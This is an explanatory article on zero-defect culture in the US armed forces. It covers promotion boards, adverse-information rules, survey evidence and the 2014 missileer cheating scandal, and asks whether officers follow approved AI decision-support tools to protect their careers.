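# Zero-defect culture and the career risk of deviating from sanctioned military tools

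## What is a zero-defect culture, and what does it mean to deviate from a sanctioned tool?

An organisation has a zero-defect culture when it treats any visible mistake as disqualifying, regardless of what the person learned from it or what else they achieved. In the United States, people use the phrase mostly in debates about the armed forces. Critics have complained for more than fifty years that one mistake can outweigh an otherwise good record, and that officers therefore learn to avoid blame.

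The complaint has taken on a new aspect now that the services press officers to use approved artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An officer who makes a mistake by following such a system can blame the system, while one who makes a mistake by overruling it can cite only their own judgment. If that difference affects careers, following the software could be the safer choice even for an officer with good reason to think it is wrong. Whether it does is uncertain, because direct evidence about officers' career motives for following AI is scarce, and much of the relevant evidence comes from older weapons systems or civilian work.

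### From missile parts to officers

Zero Defects started as the name of a factory programme. In the early 1960s, the Martin Company was building the Pershing missile for the US Army in Orlando, Florida, with Philip Crosby in charge of quality control. Lockheed Martin's company history *Zero Defects* (2018) attributes the new attitude to defects to the move from aircraft to missiles. Wartime aircraft makers had tolerated minor defects to keep production moving because mechanics could fix them during routine maintenance, but a rocket does not return for maintenance after launch. Crosby defined quality as conformance to requirements, preferred prevention to inspection, made zero defects the standard, and measured quality by the cost of failing to meet requirements. The history credits these standards with cutting the Pershing programme's rejection rate by 25 per cent and its scrap costs by 30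 per cent.

The Department of Defense began promoting Zero Defects in 1964 and published a handbook, *A Guide to Zero Defects*, in 1965. The handbook describes nearly the opposite of what the phrase later came to mean. Participation had to be voluntary. The handbook states that Zero Defects is neither a way of evaluating employees nor a technique for censuring error, and it advises managers to keep individual results off public charts. Even the numerical goals were interim and had to be attainable.

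Much of the programme's lasting success, according to the handbook, came from a procedure called Error-Cause-Removal, which depended on workers admitting to problems. A worker filled in a form naming whatever in the tools, procedures or workplace was causing mistakes. The supervisor investigated, and management then either fixed the cause or explained why it could not. One sheet-metal worker reported that he was making defective parts because his machine was too close to a wall for him to handle large sheets. The supervisor confirmed this and found that the cramped space was also dangerous. Managers moved the large sheets to other machines until they could move the wall. In the handbook's account, they might have blamed the defects on human error without the programme.

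By 1968 the Pentagon had set up such programmes across its own activities, according to the Department of Defense's *Zero Defects* (1968). Two years later, officers quoted in the US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) were using the slogan as a complaint. The Army's chief of staff had ordered the study, which drew on questionnaires from 415 officers and discussions with about 250 of them. One captain objected to an "overemphasis on zero defects" and wanted commanders to treat mistakes as lessons. A colonel described an environment that "does not tolerate less than total success", in which commanders dared not delegate because a subordinate's failure might reflect badly on them. The participants were mostly well-regarded officers at Army schools, and the study did not present them as a statistical sample of the officer corps, so their remarks are good evidence of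 how the phrase changed meaning but weaker evidence of how common the problem was.

The study also explained why the factory standard transfers poorly to the Army. Faultless performance may suit production workers with routine tasks, or technicians with nearly unlimited time, but the War College team thought it impossible for people who run complex organisations through changing missions. They wanted the Army to acknowledge publicly that it expects mistakes in training, though perfection could remain a long-term goal.

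An inspector can check a missile part against a specification written in advance, and any departure from it is a loss. Nobody can check a command decision that way, and its outcome is an unreliable test because a sound decision may end badly when the weather turns, while a poor one may end well. Officers also adjust to whatever their superiors count. Suppose a commander can choose between a demanding exercise that teaches the unit a great deal but visibly goes wrong one time in five, and a rehearsed one that teaches little and never goes wrong. If the superior counts only failures, the commander has reason to choose the rehearsed exercise every time, and no report will record the lost training.

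Officers write many of those reports themselves, a problem that does not arise with missile parts. The US Army War College team heard about inaccurate reporting from officers of every grade they sampled. They sketched a loop in which three things sustain one another: the quest for early promotion and a perfect record, the demand for immediate perfection, and the habit of passing on only good news. In this loop, superiors grow steadily less informed. The team admitted they could not separate cause from effect.

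Some military work, such as arming a weapon or connecting an aircraft's flight controls, does resemble factory work in that errors are unacceptable. Even in exacting fields, though, it matters when that standard applies. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that during an investigation into cheating, Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, objected to an environment with "no room for error all of the time" and wanted to separate training, where people will make mistakes, from testing.

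Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the name the Defense Department adopted in September 2025), was still using the phrase that month, when he told generals and admirals that the zero-defect mentality must end. The department's *Hegseth Says Promotions, Retention to be Based on Meritocracy, Not Quotas* (2025) reports that he called a blemish-free record what peacetime leaders covet most and "the worst of all incentives". The U.S. Army's *Hegseth announces series of War Department reforms in sweeping speech* quotes him as saying that, as a result, officers "execute not to lose, instead of to win".

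### Honest mistakes, negligence and misconduct

Critics of zero-defect culture and defenders of strict accountability are often thinking of different acts. An honest mistake is a wrong decision by someone who took reasonable care and acted within their authority. Negligence is failing to take the care a competent officer would have taken. Misconduct is knowingly breaking a rule or law.

The two ends of this range cause little dispute. In the same speech, Hegseth called mistakes forgivable and said the department would not tolerate hazing, bullying, racism or sexual harassment. An older U.S. Air Force commentary, *Are we a 1 mistake Air Force*, treats a pattern of mistakes as harmful to a career and a crime as probably the end of one. Negligence and many of the hard cases fall between mistakes and crimes.

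Whether a punishment reflects zero-defect culture can depend on whether the act is called a mistake or negligence. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters accidentally shot down US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, later disciplined several officers. Robert Dornan, who chaired the House subcommittee on military personnel, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that "accountability sometimes means that mistakes are career-ending". Taken literally, his statement defends zero-defect culture, but a critic of that culture could accept the same punishments by calling the acts negligent.

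Time's *Placing Blame at Any Cost* covered another Air Force crash, which happened after a maintenance worker cross-connected two rods. Others had made the same mistake before, and nobody had acted on the warning. Under the 1965 handbook's procedure, when several people make the same error, investigators should examine the equipment first. An investigation that starts by asking who made the error may never examine the equipment.

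Military aviation calls the attempt to balance both concerns a "just culture." It encourages people to report honest errors without fear of punishment, so that others can learn from them, and reserves discipline for recklessness and worse. In The Mobility Forum's *Rethinking the Commander Directed Downgrade (Q3/1) in a Just Culture World* (2022), a flying squadron commander recalled struggling at first to reconcile the idea with military accountability, worrying that airmen might escape it in exchange for safety data.

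Official policy does not settle what counts as an honest mistake. On the day of his speech, Hegseth also ordered a revision of the rules on adverse information, meaning credible unfavourable findings that selection boards may see when they compare officers for promotion. The order, in a bundle of memorandums that opens with the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), raises the standard of proof to a preponderance of the evidence and bars boards from weighing the same information at successive promotions unless the law requires it. These changes help officers who face an unproven allegation or a repeated penalty, but they do not define an honest mistake.

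That gap matters for anyone who departs from approved software. An officer who chooses the wrong road for a supply column may be judged differently for the same mistake, depending on how the road was chosen. If the approved planning software recommended it, the choice looks like an honest mistake. If the officer rejected the software's recommendation, a reviewer may wonder whether the officer was careless. If the route came from an application the service had not approved, the officer has also broken a rule.

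### Approved tools and departures from them

A sanctioned tool is a system or procedure that the institution has approved and expects its members to use. It need not involve AI; a checklist can be one. Many of the AI tools that matter for officers are decision-support systems, which analyse information or recommend actions but leave the formal decision to a person. Maven, which helps staffs find and track targets, is one. Much of officers' use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial chatbots, is also decision support.

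Approval means that the institution has accepted a tool for some purpose, but an approved tool can still give a wrong answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI decision-support systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. It also notes that combat data is scarce and that no amount of computing can remove the uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do.

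Deviation, in the sense used from here on, covers three kinds of behaviour:

- Overriding the tool's output. The software recommends a river crossing, but the officer has a fresh scouting report of soft ground there and sends the vehicles to another one.
- Declining to use the tool. A logistics officer distrusts the data feeding an approved forecasting program and works out the fuel requirement by hand.
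- Using an unapproved tool instead. A staff officer summarises reports with a commercial chatbot that the service has not cleared, because it does the job better than the approved one.

These cases differ in which rule, if any, the officer breaks. An order to use a tool requires the officer to consult it, while an order to accept its answer requires the officer to act on its recommendation. The officer at the river has complied fully with an order to use the software, since they ran it and read the result before deciding otherwise. The logistics officer has not complied with such an order. If officers had to accept every answer, the software would no longer be a decision-support system, because they would have no decision to make.

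In practice, a policy can fall between the two orders. A unit might let officers reject a recommendation but require a written justification or a superior's signature each time, while requiring neither to accept it. Officers keep the formal right to say no, but using it takes extra work and may do them greater harm later if the paperwork becomes evidence in an investigation. So a regulation that leaves the decision to the officer does not establish how free they are to reject the recommendation.

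### Following a tool one believes to be wrong

Psychological explanations of how people use automated advice usually focus on misplaced trust. Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. An officer with this bias might skip a check because the screen looks authoritative. CSET lists it among the human biases that users of military decision support must understand, especially under stress. It adds that large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can worsen the problem by presenting false information confidently. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject algorithmic advice that is correct or more reliable than their own judgment.

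A defensive decision protects the decision-maker from blame even though another option looks better for the mission. Someone can judge the tool correctly and still make one. The officer at the river, for example, might be convinced by the scouting report that the vehicles will bog down at the recommended crossing, but send them there anyway because nobody will ask hard questions about a delay at the recommended site. To an observer, this looks the same as automation bias, because in both cases the software was wrong and the human went along with it.

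One way to tell a defensive officer from one with automation bias is to imagine that no failure would reach their record. The defensive officer would then change the order, while the biased officer, who believes the software, would leave it alone. Training about the tool's limits may help with automation bias, but it does little for an officer who already knows the limits and is worried about a promotion board.

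People who fear blame may follow a tool's advice or reject it, depending on which error their institution punishes harder. In a unit where superiors scorn anyone who "let the computer decide", people protect themselves by rejecting even good advice, which an observer could easily mistake for algorithm aversion.

### The claim as four links

The suspicion that approved tools offer career protection is really a chain of four claims:

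1. Visible errors damage officers' careers.
2. Errors made by deviating from a sanctioned tool cost more than errors made by following it.
3. Officers know this and act on it.
4. The officer's judgment is sometimes better than the tool's.

The argument fails if any of its steps is false. If visible errors hurt careers equally whether or not the officer followed the tool, a zero-defect culture would make officers timid without giving them a reason to follow software for protection. If deviating does make an error more damaging to a career, but officers don't know this or care more about the mission, the incentive won't change their behavior. And if the tool were always at least as good as the officer, following it for selfish reasons would do no harm.

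The fourth link can hold even if the tool is more accurate than officers on average, because the tool can still be wrong when an officer has information it lacks, such as that scouting report. But officers must be able to recognise some of those occasions at the time. An officer who merely feels sure, and is wrong as often as right, would do better to follow the tool, whatever the motive.

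## How can one visible error stall an officer's career?

An error does lasting damage to an officer's career mainly when it is recorded in writing. A selection board, the panel of senior officers that recommends whom to promote, may convene years later, and its members may never have met the officer. They know about the error only from what someone wrote, and they read it alongside the records of other officers competing for a limited number of places.

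### Promotion under the 1980 act

The Defense Officer Personnel Management Act of 1980 (DOPMA) set up that competition. It replaced a patchwork of rules with one framework for appointing, promoting, separating and retiring officers. With some exceptions, new officers enter this closed system at the low grades, and the services fill every higher grade from within.

Officers of similar seniority come up for promotion together. Those facing their first regular board for a grade are "in the zone", and those an earlier board passed over are "above the zone". The board may recommend no more than a set number from each competitive category, a group of officers in related fields.

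DOPMA also sets the up-or-out rule. A captain or major passed over by two promotion boards must generally leave, unless they are close to retirement or the service decides to keep them. Lieutenant colonels who miss promotion may stay, but only up to a fixed length of service.

The services make exceptions that let some officers keep serving without being promoted. In late 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) announced that boards might consider keeping medical and dental majors who had missed promotion five times. Under the U.S. Navy's (2025) "Up and Stay" initiative, some commanders who teach as military professors can serve for 30 years without making captain.

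### From the accident to the file

Suppose the officer who rejected the software's river crossing because of a scouting report is an Army captain. At the crossing the captain chose instead, a truck overturns and injures two soldiers.

The captain's commander can order an administrative investigation, and it takes little to justify one. The commander needs only credible information, which a U.S. Army (2025) directive defines as information that would lead a reasonable authority to inquire further, even if a preponderance of the evidence does not yet support it. An overturned truck with two casualties is plainly more than speculation and meets that standard.

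If the investigator finds that the captain failed to have anyone inspect the far bank, and the commander approves the finding, the commander's legal adviser must record it in a central database under the U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2023-03 (Army Adverse Information Program)* (2023). The directive extended this requirement, and the right to respond to adverse information, to every officer from second lieutenant up. A finding about a 24-year-old lieutenant can therefore still be in the database when that officer is considered for promotion to major.

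The commander also has to decide what to do about the captain. A private talk may be enough. A written reprimand is more serious, and a board will see it if it goes in the captain's permanent file but may never see it if it stays in a local one. The U.S. Army regulation on such material is meant to stop unsubstantiated, irrelevant or out-of-date information from harming anyone. Relief for cause, which is more serious than a reprimand, means removing an officer early from an assignment because of their performance. In the Army, it triggers a separate evaluation report outside the annual cycle.

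A superior has discretion at each of these points, so two captains who have the same kind of truck accident can end up with very different files. One may contain nothing about the accident, while the other contains a finding, a reprimand and a relief report.

### The evaluation report

Even if the commander takes no action beyond a private talk, the accident can affect the captain's next evaluation report. The fullest recent account of these reports is *Military Officer Performance* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. A 2022 law required the review.

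GAO identified 11 key practices for performance evaluation from published research and checked the policies of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force against them. All four services fully met the same five practices. None fully met the one that calls for regularly reviewing its evaluation system. The Army's last review ended in 2014, and the Marine Corps' last major study dated from 1996. The Navy and Air Force had no process for reviewing whether ratings were accurate. GAO made 20 recommendations, and the Defense Department agreed with 19 and partly agreed with the other.

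GAO's auditors also interviewed 19 officers who had sat on promotion boards since 2020 and 31 other active-duty officers. They drew names at random from service lists, but participation was voluntary, and GAO warns against generalising from so few people. GAO did not set out to measure how much a mistake harms an officer's career. The interviews are most useful for showing how a performance report that looks favourable can ruin a candidate's chance of promotion.

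Two superiors normally write an Army officer's evaluation report. The rater assesses performance by ticking one of four boxes, from "excels" to "unsatisfactory", and adds comments. The senior rater assesses potential. Over a whole career, a rater may give the top box to no more than half of the officers rated in each grade. The Army has long put a similar limit on the senior rater's top box. Army officials told GAO that the rater's cap controls inflation, but it also leads raters to ration top marks. A rater may give a strong officer a middling mark to save a top one for a later officer, and one officer told GAO that raters may withhold high marks from people close to retirement. Because a rater must deny the top box to at least half the captains anyway, a visible error such as an overturned truck is a convenient reason to deny it to a particular captain.

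The cap limits box ratings but not written comments, so raters inflate their praise. Sixteen of the 19 board members knew of phrases that raters use to signal to boards, such as "promote immediately", "future general" and "enthusiastically recommend". When these are missing, or the language is vague, the board infers that the rater does not back the officer. A civilian employer might welcome "a dependable captain who met every requirement", but a board used to reading "future general" could take it as advice to promote someone else. Board members said they had learned what the phrases mean through experience, not training, so a rater who knows them poorly could harm an officer by accident.

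This makes it hard to report a mistake fairly. A rater might usefully write that the captain misjudged a river bank in March but had become the battalion's most careful planner by October. One officer told GAO that reports contain only positive accounts, with little about what needs to improve. Among such reports, the mistake in March would stand out far more than the improvement by October. A sympathetic rater has good reason to omit the mistake, and a board may then take any mention of an error as a deliberate warning.

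Spoken feedback seems to carry less risk. One officer said they received critical feedback in an end-of-cycle session and improved without harm to their career. But 15 of the 31 officers had received no feedback with their latest report. Army officials told GAO that formal or documented counselling can itself have a negative connotation for majors and above.

### What the law requires a board to see

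The U.S. Code's *Information furnished to selection boards* (10 U.S.C. 615) limits what a board may learn about a candidate and requires it to see certain information. Boards may receive material from the official personnel file, other substantiated and relevant information that the service secretary approves, and whatever the officer sends them. For the grades that the section covers, they must also receive "any credible information of an adverse nature", including any substantiated adverse finding from an officially documented investigation. Every board member must have this adverse information at every stage of the deliberations, and the officer has a right to see it first and to comment.

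Congress introduced mandatory disclosure in 2006, but only for officers competing for general or admiral. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, enacted in December 2019, extended it to regular officers considered for major (lieutenant commander in the Navy) or above. For ranks below general and admiral, the change took effect with boards that met after 1 January 2021. Reserve officers are covered only when they compete for colonel (captain in the Navy) or above.

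An error can count even earlier if it becomes public. The U.S. Air Force announced that, under Defense Department rules, promotion boards for regular captains must also see adverse information that has drawn significant media attention or is of interest to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Two lieutenants could make the same mistake, and only the one whose mistake reached the newspapers would have to explain it to the board.

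Army officials played down the change when it arrived. *Promotion boards to receive adverse information earlier when considering officers*, an Army News Service article by Thomas Brading (2021), quotes Major General Douglas Stitt, then the Army's director of military personnel management, who called it mostly a change of sequence. Boards previously chose officers from the performance file alone, and the Army screened those selected afterwards. Boards now see reprimands, reliefs, non-judicial punishments and summaries of substantiated investigations while they are still choosing.

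An error can matter more when a board sees it before choosing whom to promote than when it comes up in screening afterward. Screeners ask whether the error is bad enough to undo a promotion. A board comparing a hundred glowing files for 70 places needs reasons to rank one officer below another, and even a forgivable error gives it one. If the error moves a captain from 65th to 75th, the captain misses promotion, while an officer who drops from 10th to 20th still gets it. A board that sincerely believes in forgiving mistakes can therefore still end the careers of officers near the cutoff.

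An officer can also lose a promotion after a board has recommended it. If the service secretary finds that the board never saw credible adverse information it should have seen, the secretary can convene a special selection review board, which Congress created in January 2021. The U.S. Code lays down the procedure:

1. The service keeps the officer's name off the published promotion list and does not send it forward for appointment.
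2. The officer receives the adverse information and may comment on it.
3. The review board compares the officer's record, now including that information, with sample records of people the first board selected and people it rejected. The service must present the files without disclosing whose case is under review.
4. To keep the recommendation, the officer must rank in the upper half of the review board's list or above the best of the rejected sample. The officer must also be comparable to those selected, and a majority must vote in favour.

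An officer who does not pass has "failed of selection", which has the same effect as being passed over, so it counts towards up-or-out. The secretary can instead hold the information for the next regular board, an option Congress added in 2022.

Some official guidance discourages boards from rejecting candidates over a single error. The U.S. Navy's *FY-28 Administrative Selection Board Precept* (2026) governs the boards that screen people for career milestones and special programmes, not promotion boards. It requires members to consider documented misconduct and poor performance, but it also rejects "blind adherence to a zero-defect mentality". Members must not discount a candidate who would have been selected if not for a single incident, and exceptional performance afterwards largely resolves the concern. This helps a candidate with one old error, but much less if the error led to weaker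 ratings or a lost command, because the candidate then has more than a single incident to overcome.

### Three boards in a row

A blemish that costs little at one board can cost a great deal over a career, because an officer must pass one board after another. The three field grades are major, lieutenant colonel and colonel; the Navy calls them lieutenant commander, commander and captain. Guidelines from the Department of Defense (2014) set desired promotion opportunities of 80, 70 and 50 per cent for them, which the services may vary. Multiplied together, the three figures leave 28 per cent:

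0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.28

Out of 100 captains who stay and compete at every stage, about 28 would become colonels. The table compares that figure with three invented cases. No published study gives the reduced chances used in those cases. They only show how the multiplication works.

| Assumed effect of the blemish | Major | Lieutenant colonel | Colonel | Chance of passing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
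| None | 80% | 70% | 50% | 28% |
| Ten points lower at every board | 70% | 60% | 40% | 16.8% |
| Ten points lower at the first board only | 70% | 70% | 50% | 24.5% |
| Half the chance at the first board only | 40% | 70% | 50% | 14% |

An error that lowers an officer's chance of selection by ten percentage points at every promotion board cuts the chance of reaching colonel by two-fifths, even though no single board treats the officer very harshly. If the error counts at only one board, the chance falls by an eighth. The damage therefore depends heavily on whether later boards weigh the same finding again, which the Pentagon's September 2025 memorandum on adverse information is meant to limit.

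A strong officer has more to lose than the average officer the guidelines describe. An officer with promotion chances of 95, 90 and 80 per cent has a 68 per cent chance of becoming a colonel. If each chance drops by ten points, the overall chance falls to about 48 per cent, a loss of 21 points, compared with 11 for the average officer. If officers think this way, the most promising ones have the strongest career reason to avoid a visible error.

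This calculation is a simplification. Promotion opportunity is the number of officers selected divided by the number in the zone, but some of those selected come from outside the zone, so the figure is not exactly one officer's chance of promotion. The calculation also leaves out officers who leave by choice and those who are promoted on a second attempt.

An older paper, *Officer Promotion by Race Ethnicity and Gender*, found that promotion rates were close to the guidelines in every service except the Army, which promoted more officers to major and lieutenant colonel. Promotion looks much harder in the Air Force Personnel Center's *Air Force releases latest field grade officer promotions* (2026). A board chose 1,166 new lieutenant colonels from 2,292 candidates, or 51 per cent, against a guideline of 70 per cent. Rates ranged from 37 per cent in cross-functional operations to 62 per cent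 in combat support.

But the Air Force did not separate first-time candidates from those whom earlier boards had passed over, and including the second group lowers the percentage. If about 1,670 of the 2,292 were first-time candidates, the 1,166 selections would amount to a 70 per cent opportunity. The published totals don't show whether the board met the guideline.

They also conceal how poor the odds can be at a second attempt. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen Faced Less Competition for Promotion to Lieutenant Colonel in 2024*, the selection rate for above-zone officers in information warfare fell from 19.3 to 4.4 per cent. The U.S. Navy's *Order Convening the FY-27 Promotion Selection Boards* requires equal consideration for in-zone and above-zone candidates in its reserve. Even with equal consideration, above-zone officers tend to do worse because an earlier board has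 already ranked them below the line. If an officer's error was recent at the first board, the second may come too soon, or offer too few places, for the officer to recover.

### Errors that leave no record

Many errors never reach a promotion board. Brading reports that the Army does not count minor traffic offences that require no court appearance. It also excludes substantiated conduct more than ten years old, unless a court-martial could have punished it with a punitive discharge and more than a year's confinement. A captain's misjudgement can therefore be too old to count when the board for colonel meets, though perhaps not when the board for major does.

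Under a U.S. Navy (2007) instruction for flag-officer boards, non-punitive letters and records of non-punitive counselling did not count as adverse information, because the service did not keep them in its systems of records. An investigation that substantiated the misconduct behind such a letter did count. A commander could therefore correct an officer quietly only if nobody had already opened a formal inquiry.

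The U.S. Navy precept lets members of its screening boards discuss what they personally know of a candidate's professional qualifications, but they may share adverse knowledge only if it appears in the record or other material before the board. This protects candidates from rumour. It also means that a serious error may have no effect if nobody documented it, while a modest one on file counts at every vote.

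Good decisions to deviate are also largely missing from the record. Suppose the captain's crossing had worked. The trucks arrive on time, and nobody investigates an uneventful delivery. Nobody drives a truck onto the soft ground at the recommended site to see whether it would sink, so even the captain cannot prove that the decision made any difference. Files do hold awards, and a rater could mention the captain's judgement, but the rater would have to know about the choice, believe that the software was wrong, and use part of a short narrative covering a whole year to describe an avoided accident.

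If the captain overrides the software ten times and is wrong once, the only record of those ten decisions may be the investigation into the mistake. But uneventful deliveries also go unrecorded when captains follow the software, and a commander can still investigate if the trucks sink at the crossing it recommended. The missing record of good deviations therefore does not by itself make following the tool safer for a captain's career.

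## How good is the evidence that US officers work under a zero-defect culture?

Law and regulation show how a mistake can keep an officer from being promoted. It is much harder to find out how often this happens, because selection boards do not explain why they passed someone over. Critics therefore base their case on the incentives officers face, surveys, and a few investigations into how officers behaved under pressure to be perfect.

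### The published critiques

Some critics blame zero-defect culture on the cuts that followed the Cold War. Captain Jesse Moyles, a company commander writing in the Marine Corps Gazette (2020), takes the argument from a 1999 thesis by Robert Kissel, an Army lieutenant colonel. Between 1989 and 1999 the services shed 40 per cent of their manpower. They made promotion harder and convened boards to decide whom to retire early. Raters who knew this inflated their reports, so the boards had to separate officers by small details. Careerist officers concluded that the best way to stay in was to limit their exposure to risk. Many did stay, and over the next 30 years they taught their subordinates to work the same way.

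The first steps are plausible, since a blemish on an officer's record that a growing service can overlook may decide the officer's case when the service is shrinking. The last step, in which caution passes from one generation to the next, is a guess with no data behind it. Officers were already complaining of zero defects to the US Army War College in 1970, so the drawdown may have made the problem worse but cannot have started it.

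Moyles puts most of the blame on DOPMA, the 1980 personnel act, and bases his argument on pensions. About 75 per cent of Marine captains make major, at around 11 years of service, and 68 per cent of majors make lieutenant colonel. Officers who reach 20 years receive a pension worth a couple of million dollars or more. Few resign between their 13th and 16th years, and those the service forces out during that period get only a fraction of that value. A major at this stage has a strong financial reason to show the promotion board an unblemished record.

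Moyles also describes how such commanders protect themselves by requiring risk worksheets, safety briefings and checklists before Marines go on leave. They know these measures probably won't prevent any accidents, but when one happens they can show that they did something. These are defensive decisions in the sense used here, though Moyles gives no figures for how common they are.

Moyles proposes letting qualified officers stay in jobs they do well instead of forcing them up or out. But complaints about zero-defect culture are older than the act. The natural test of his theory would be to compare officers who face up-or-out with officers exempt from it, and he does not do this.

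Milan Vego, a professor at the Naval War College, argued in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 2018 that when a service punishes every error, subordinates wait for instructions and superiors issue ever more detailed ones to make sure nothing goes wrong. This conflicts with mission command, the doctrine of stating the aim and letting subordinates decide how to reach it. Mission command needs subordinates who will act on a changed situation without waiting for orders, and some of their decisions will turn out badly. The German officers who developed the doctrine thought inaction much worse than an honest error of judgment.

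That reasoning holds wherever superiors punish honest errors. Vego is less persuasive when he argues that the Navy is such a place. He defines zero tolerance as a policy that leaves superiors no discretion over punishment, yet commanders have a good deal of discretion over reprimands and evaluation reports. His evidence is a "widespread perception" in the service and a comparison with the admirals of the Second World War. Chester Nimitz ran a destroyer aground, Raymond Spruance received a reprimand from the Secretary of the Navy, and Ernest King had negative fitness reports. Vego doubts that any of them would make captain today. Nobody can test that, and the comparison leaves out the officers of their generation who made similar mistakes and never recovered.

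The two critiques are also less independent than they look, because Moyles and Vego both rely on Kissel's thesis and cite General Charles Krulak, the Marine commandant who attacked the zero-defect mentality in the 1990s.

Tier argues in *Loss of Confidence* that the Army promotes officers who please their superiors, whatever their results. His example is Douglas Macgregor, an outspoken critic whom the Army passed over for brigade command despite a strong performance at its National Training Center and a medal for valour. If Tier is right, contradicting a superior might hurt an officer's career even when nothing goes wrong, and a culture that punishes dissent could be mistaken for a zero-defect one.

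### What officers tell surveyors

Vego's survey evidence comes from the 2014 Navy Retention Study, an unofficial project led by Commander Guy Snodgrass. More than 5,000 sailors answered online, and nearly 90 per cent of the officers among them agreed that the Navy has a risk-averse culture, according to The Washington Times (2014). *Deja Vu* (2014), a blog post that reproduces the key findings, adds that 49.4 per cent of respondents did not want their boss's job. The study's summary links this to risk aversion (68.7 per cent) and administrative burden (56.4 per cent), but does not identify the group those percentages describe.

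The organisers spread the survey through social media and word of mouth. Santicola (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Navy Policy*, compared the result to a petition, because people with a grievance are more likely to seek out a survey about grievances. The objection is sound, although Santicola was a Navy lawyer defending the service's practice of publicising the dismissal of commanders. If only half of all naval officers thought the Navy risk-averse, but they were nine times as likely to respond as the rest, 90 per cent of the responses would describe it that way. The sample also over-represented mid-level officers and experienced enlisted sailors, as Task & Purpose's *New Navy Retention Survey Doesn’t Represent Sailor Demographics* pointed out.

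A self-selected sample can still show that a complaint exists and what reasons people give for it. Several thousand sailors chose to answer, and the officers among them overwhelmingly shared one view. But the Navy cannot tell from their answers what proportion of its officers hold that view.

The Army has better data from an annual survey by its Center for Army Leadership, which invites a random sample of leaders, from sergeants to colonels, to take part. More than 22,000 responded in late 2010. About a quarter believed that their unit held honest mistakes against them, and nearly a third that it promoted a zero-defect mentality (McIlvaine, 2011, *Survey suggests Army focus on improving leader development*). These figures combine the answers of officers and sergeants.

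The Army put the survey's sampling error at 0.6 of a percentage point, but that covers only random variation in who was sampled, and only 16.1 per cent of those invited replied. If a quarter of the respondents said that their unit held mistakes against them, they made up about 4 per cent of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere between 4 and 88 per cent, depending on how the others would have answered. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey is much less precise than its margin of error suggests.

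The officers who reply may also be the more successful ones. The next year's survey, *2011 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)* (Riley, Conrad and colleagues, 2012), reports a response rate of 27.5 per cent among active-duty majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, against 15.1 per cent among lieutenants and captains. The senior group had already passed at least one competitive promotion board. The survey also left out officers whose careers a mistake had ended, because they were no longer in the Army.

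Differences in wording may explain part of the gap between the Army's third and the Navy study's 90 per cent. The Army's question was about people's own unit, while the Navy study's was about the whole service, and people often judge an institution more harshly than the colleagues they know. Riley and colleagues found a mild form of this pattern in views of leadership. Respondents thought 62 per cent of leaders in their organisation were effective, but 65 per cent rated their own superior effective, and 76 per cent of supervisors said the same of their subordinates.

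Some respondents to the 2010 survey made the opposite complaint. Only 38 per cent thought the Army was heading in the right direction for the next decade, and the most common explanation was that it lacked discipline or had become too soft. Among junior sergeants, 74 per cent chose lack of discipline as a reason, compared with 35 per cent of lieutenants and captains, so a captain and a sergeant can disagree about how forgiving the same unit is.

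More recent surveys provide only indirect evidence. *The Army doesn't know why junior officers are leaving* (Army Times, 2023) describes its writer's survey of junior officers who had left or planned to leave. Poor leadership was nearly as strong a motive for leaving as the desire for freedom. But "poor leadership" covers much besides intolerance of mistakes, and such a survey over-represents unhappy officers.

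### Cheating for a perfect score

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. They were missileers, mostly lieutenants and captains, who stand watch over nuclear missiles. Agents working on a drug case had found test material on officers' phones.

Missileers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90 per cent, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Lowther, who served on the team that investigated cheating on these tests, writes in *A year later* (2015) that none of the missileers involved cheated in order to pass. He says they wanted 100 per cent, to improve their prospects and avoid punishment. At the 2014 briefing, Air Force secretary Deborah Lee James said that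 in some cases scores had been the only thing separating those who got promoted from those who did not.

The unofficial standard of a perfect score was much harder to meet than the official pass mark. A missileer who knew the job thoroughly and answered each question correctly 97 per cent of the time would have about a 99 per cent chance of passing a 30-question test, which allowed three errors. The same officer would have about a 40 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.97 multiplied by itself 30 times) and about a 6 per cent chance of three perfect scores in one month.

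Investigators substantiated the allegations against 79 officers in a wing with roughly 200 missileers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 28 of them had both sent and received answers, four had only sent them, and nine had asked for answers and got them. Another 30 had received test information, three had asked without success, and five had known and kept quiet. The sharing went back to November 2011.

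A later retest supports Lowther's view that the crews could pass without cheating. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 95.6 per cent of 472 missile officers across the force passed, in line with past results. The investigators also blamed the cheats' superiors. The Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* quotes their finding that leaders pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might fall short.

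Missileers had other motives besides fear for their careers. An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) found that they worked hard partly to escape crew duty, since instructors stood two watches a month instead of eight. Lowther adds that the missile force had lost people, money and a sense of purpose since the Cold War. Inspections became harsher after nuclear-handling blunders in 2007 and 2008, and already short-staffed crews came under more pressure.

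The pressure was also not enough by itself to produce cheating on this scale. Wilson said that all three missile wings had the same demand for perfection, but investigators found cheating only at Malmstrom. Four officers there were at the centre of the ring, three of them also under investigation over drugs, and Wilson thought the incident would probably not have happened without them. Reporters at the briefing doubted that the other bases were free of cheating. The Air Force had asked every crew member at those bases about compromised tests, but it had not searched their phones, and people seldom admit to an offence that could get them fired.

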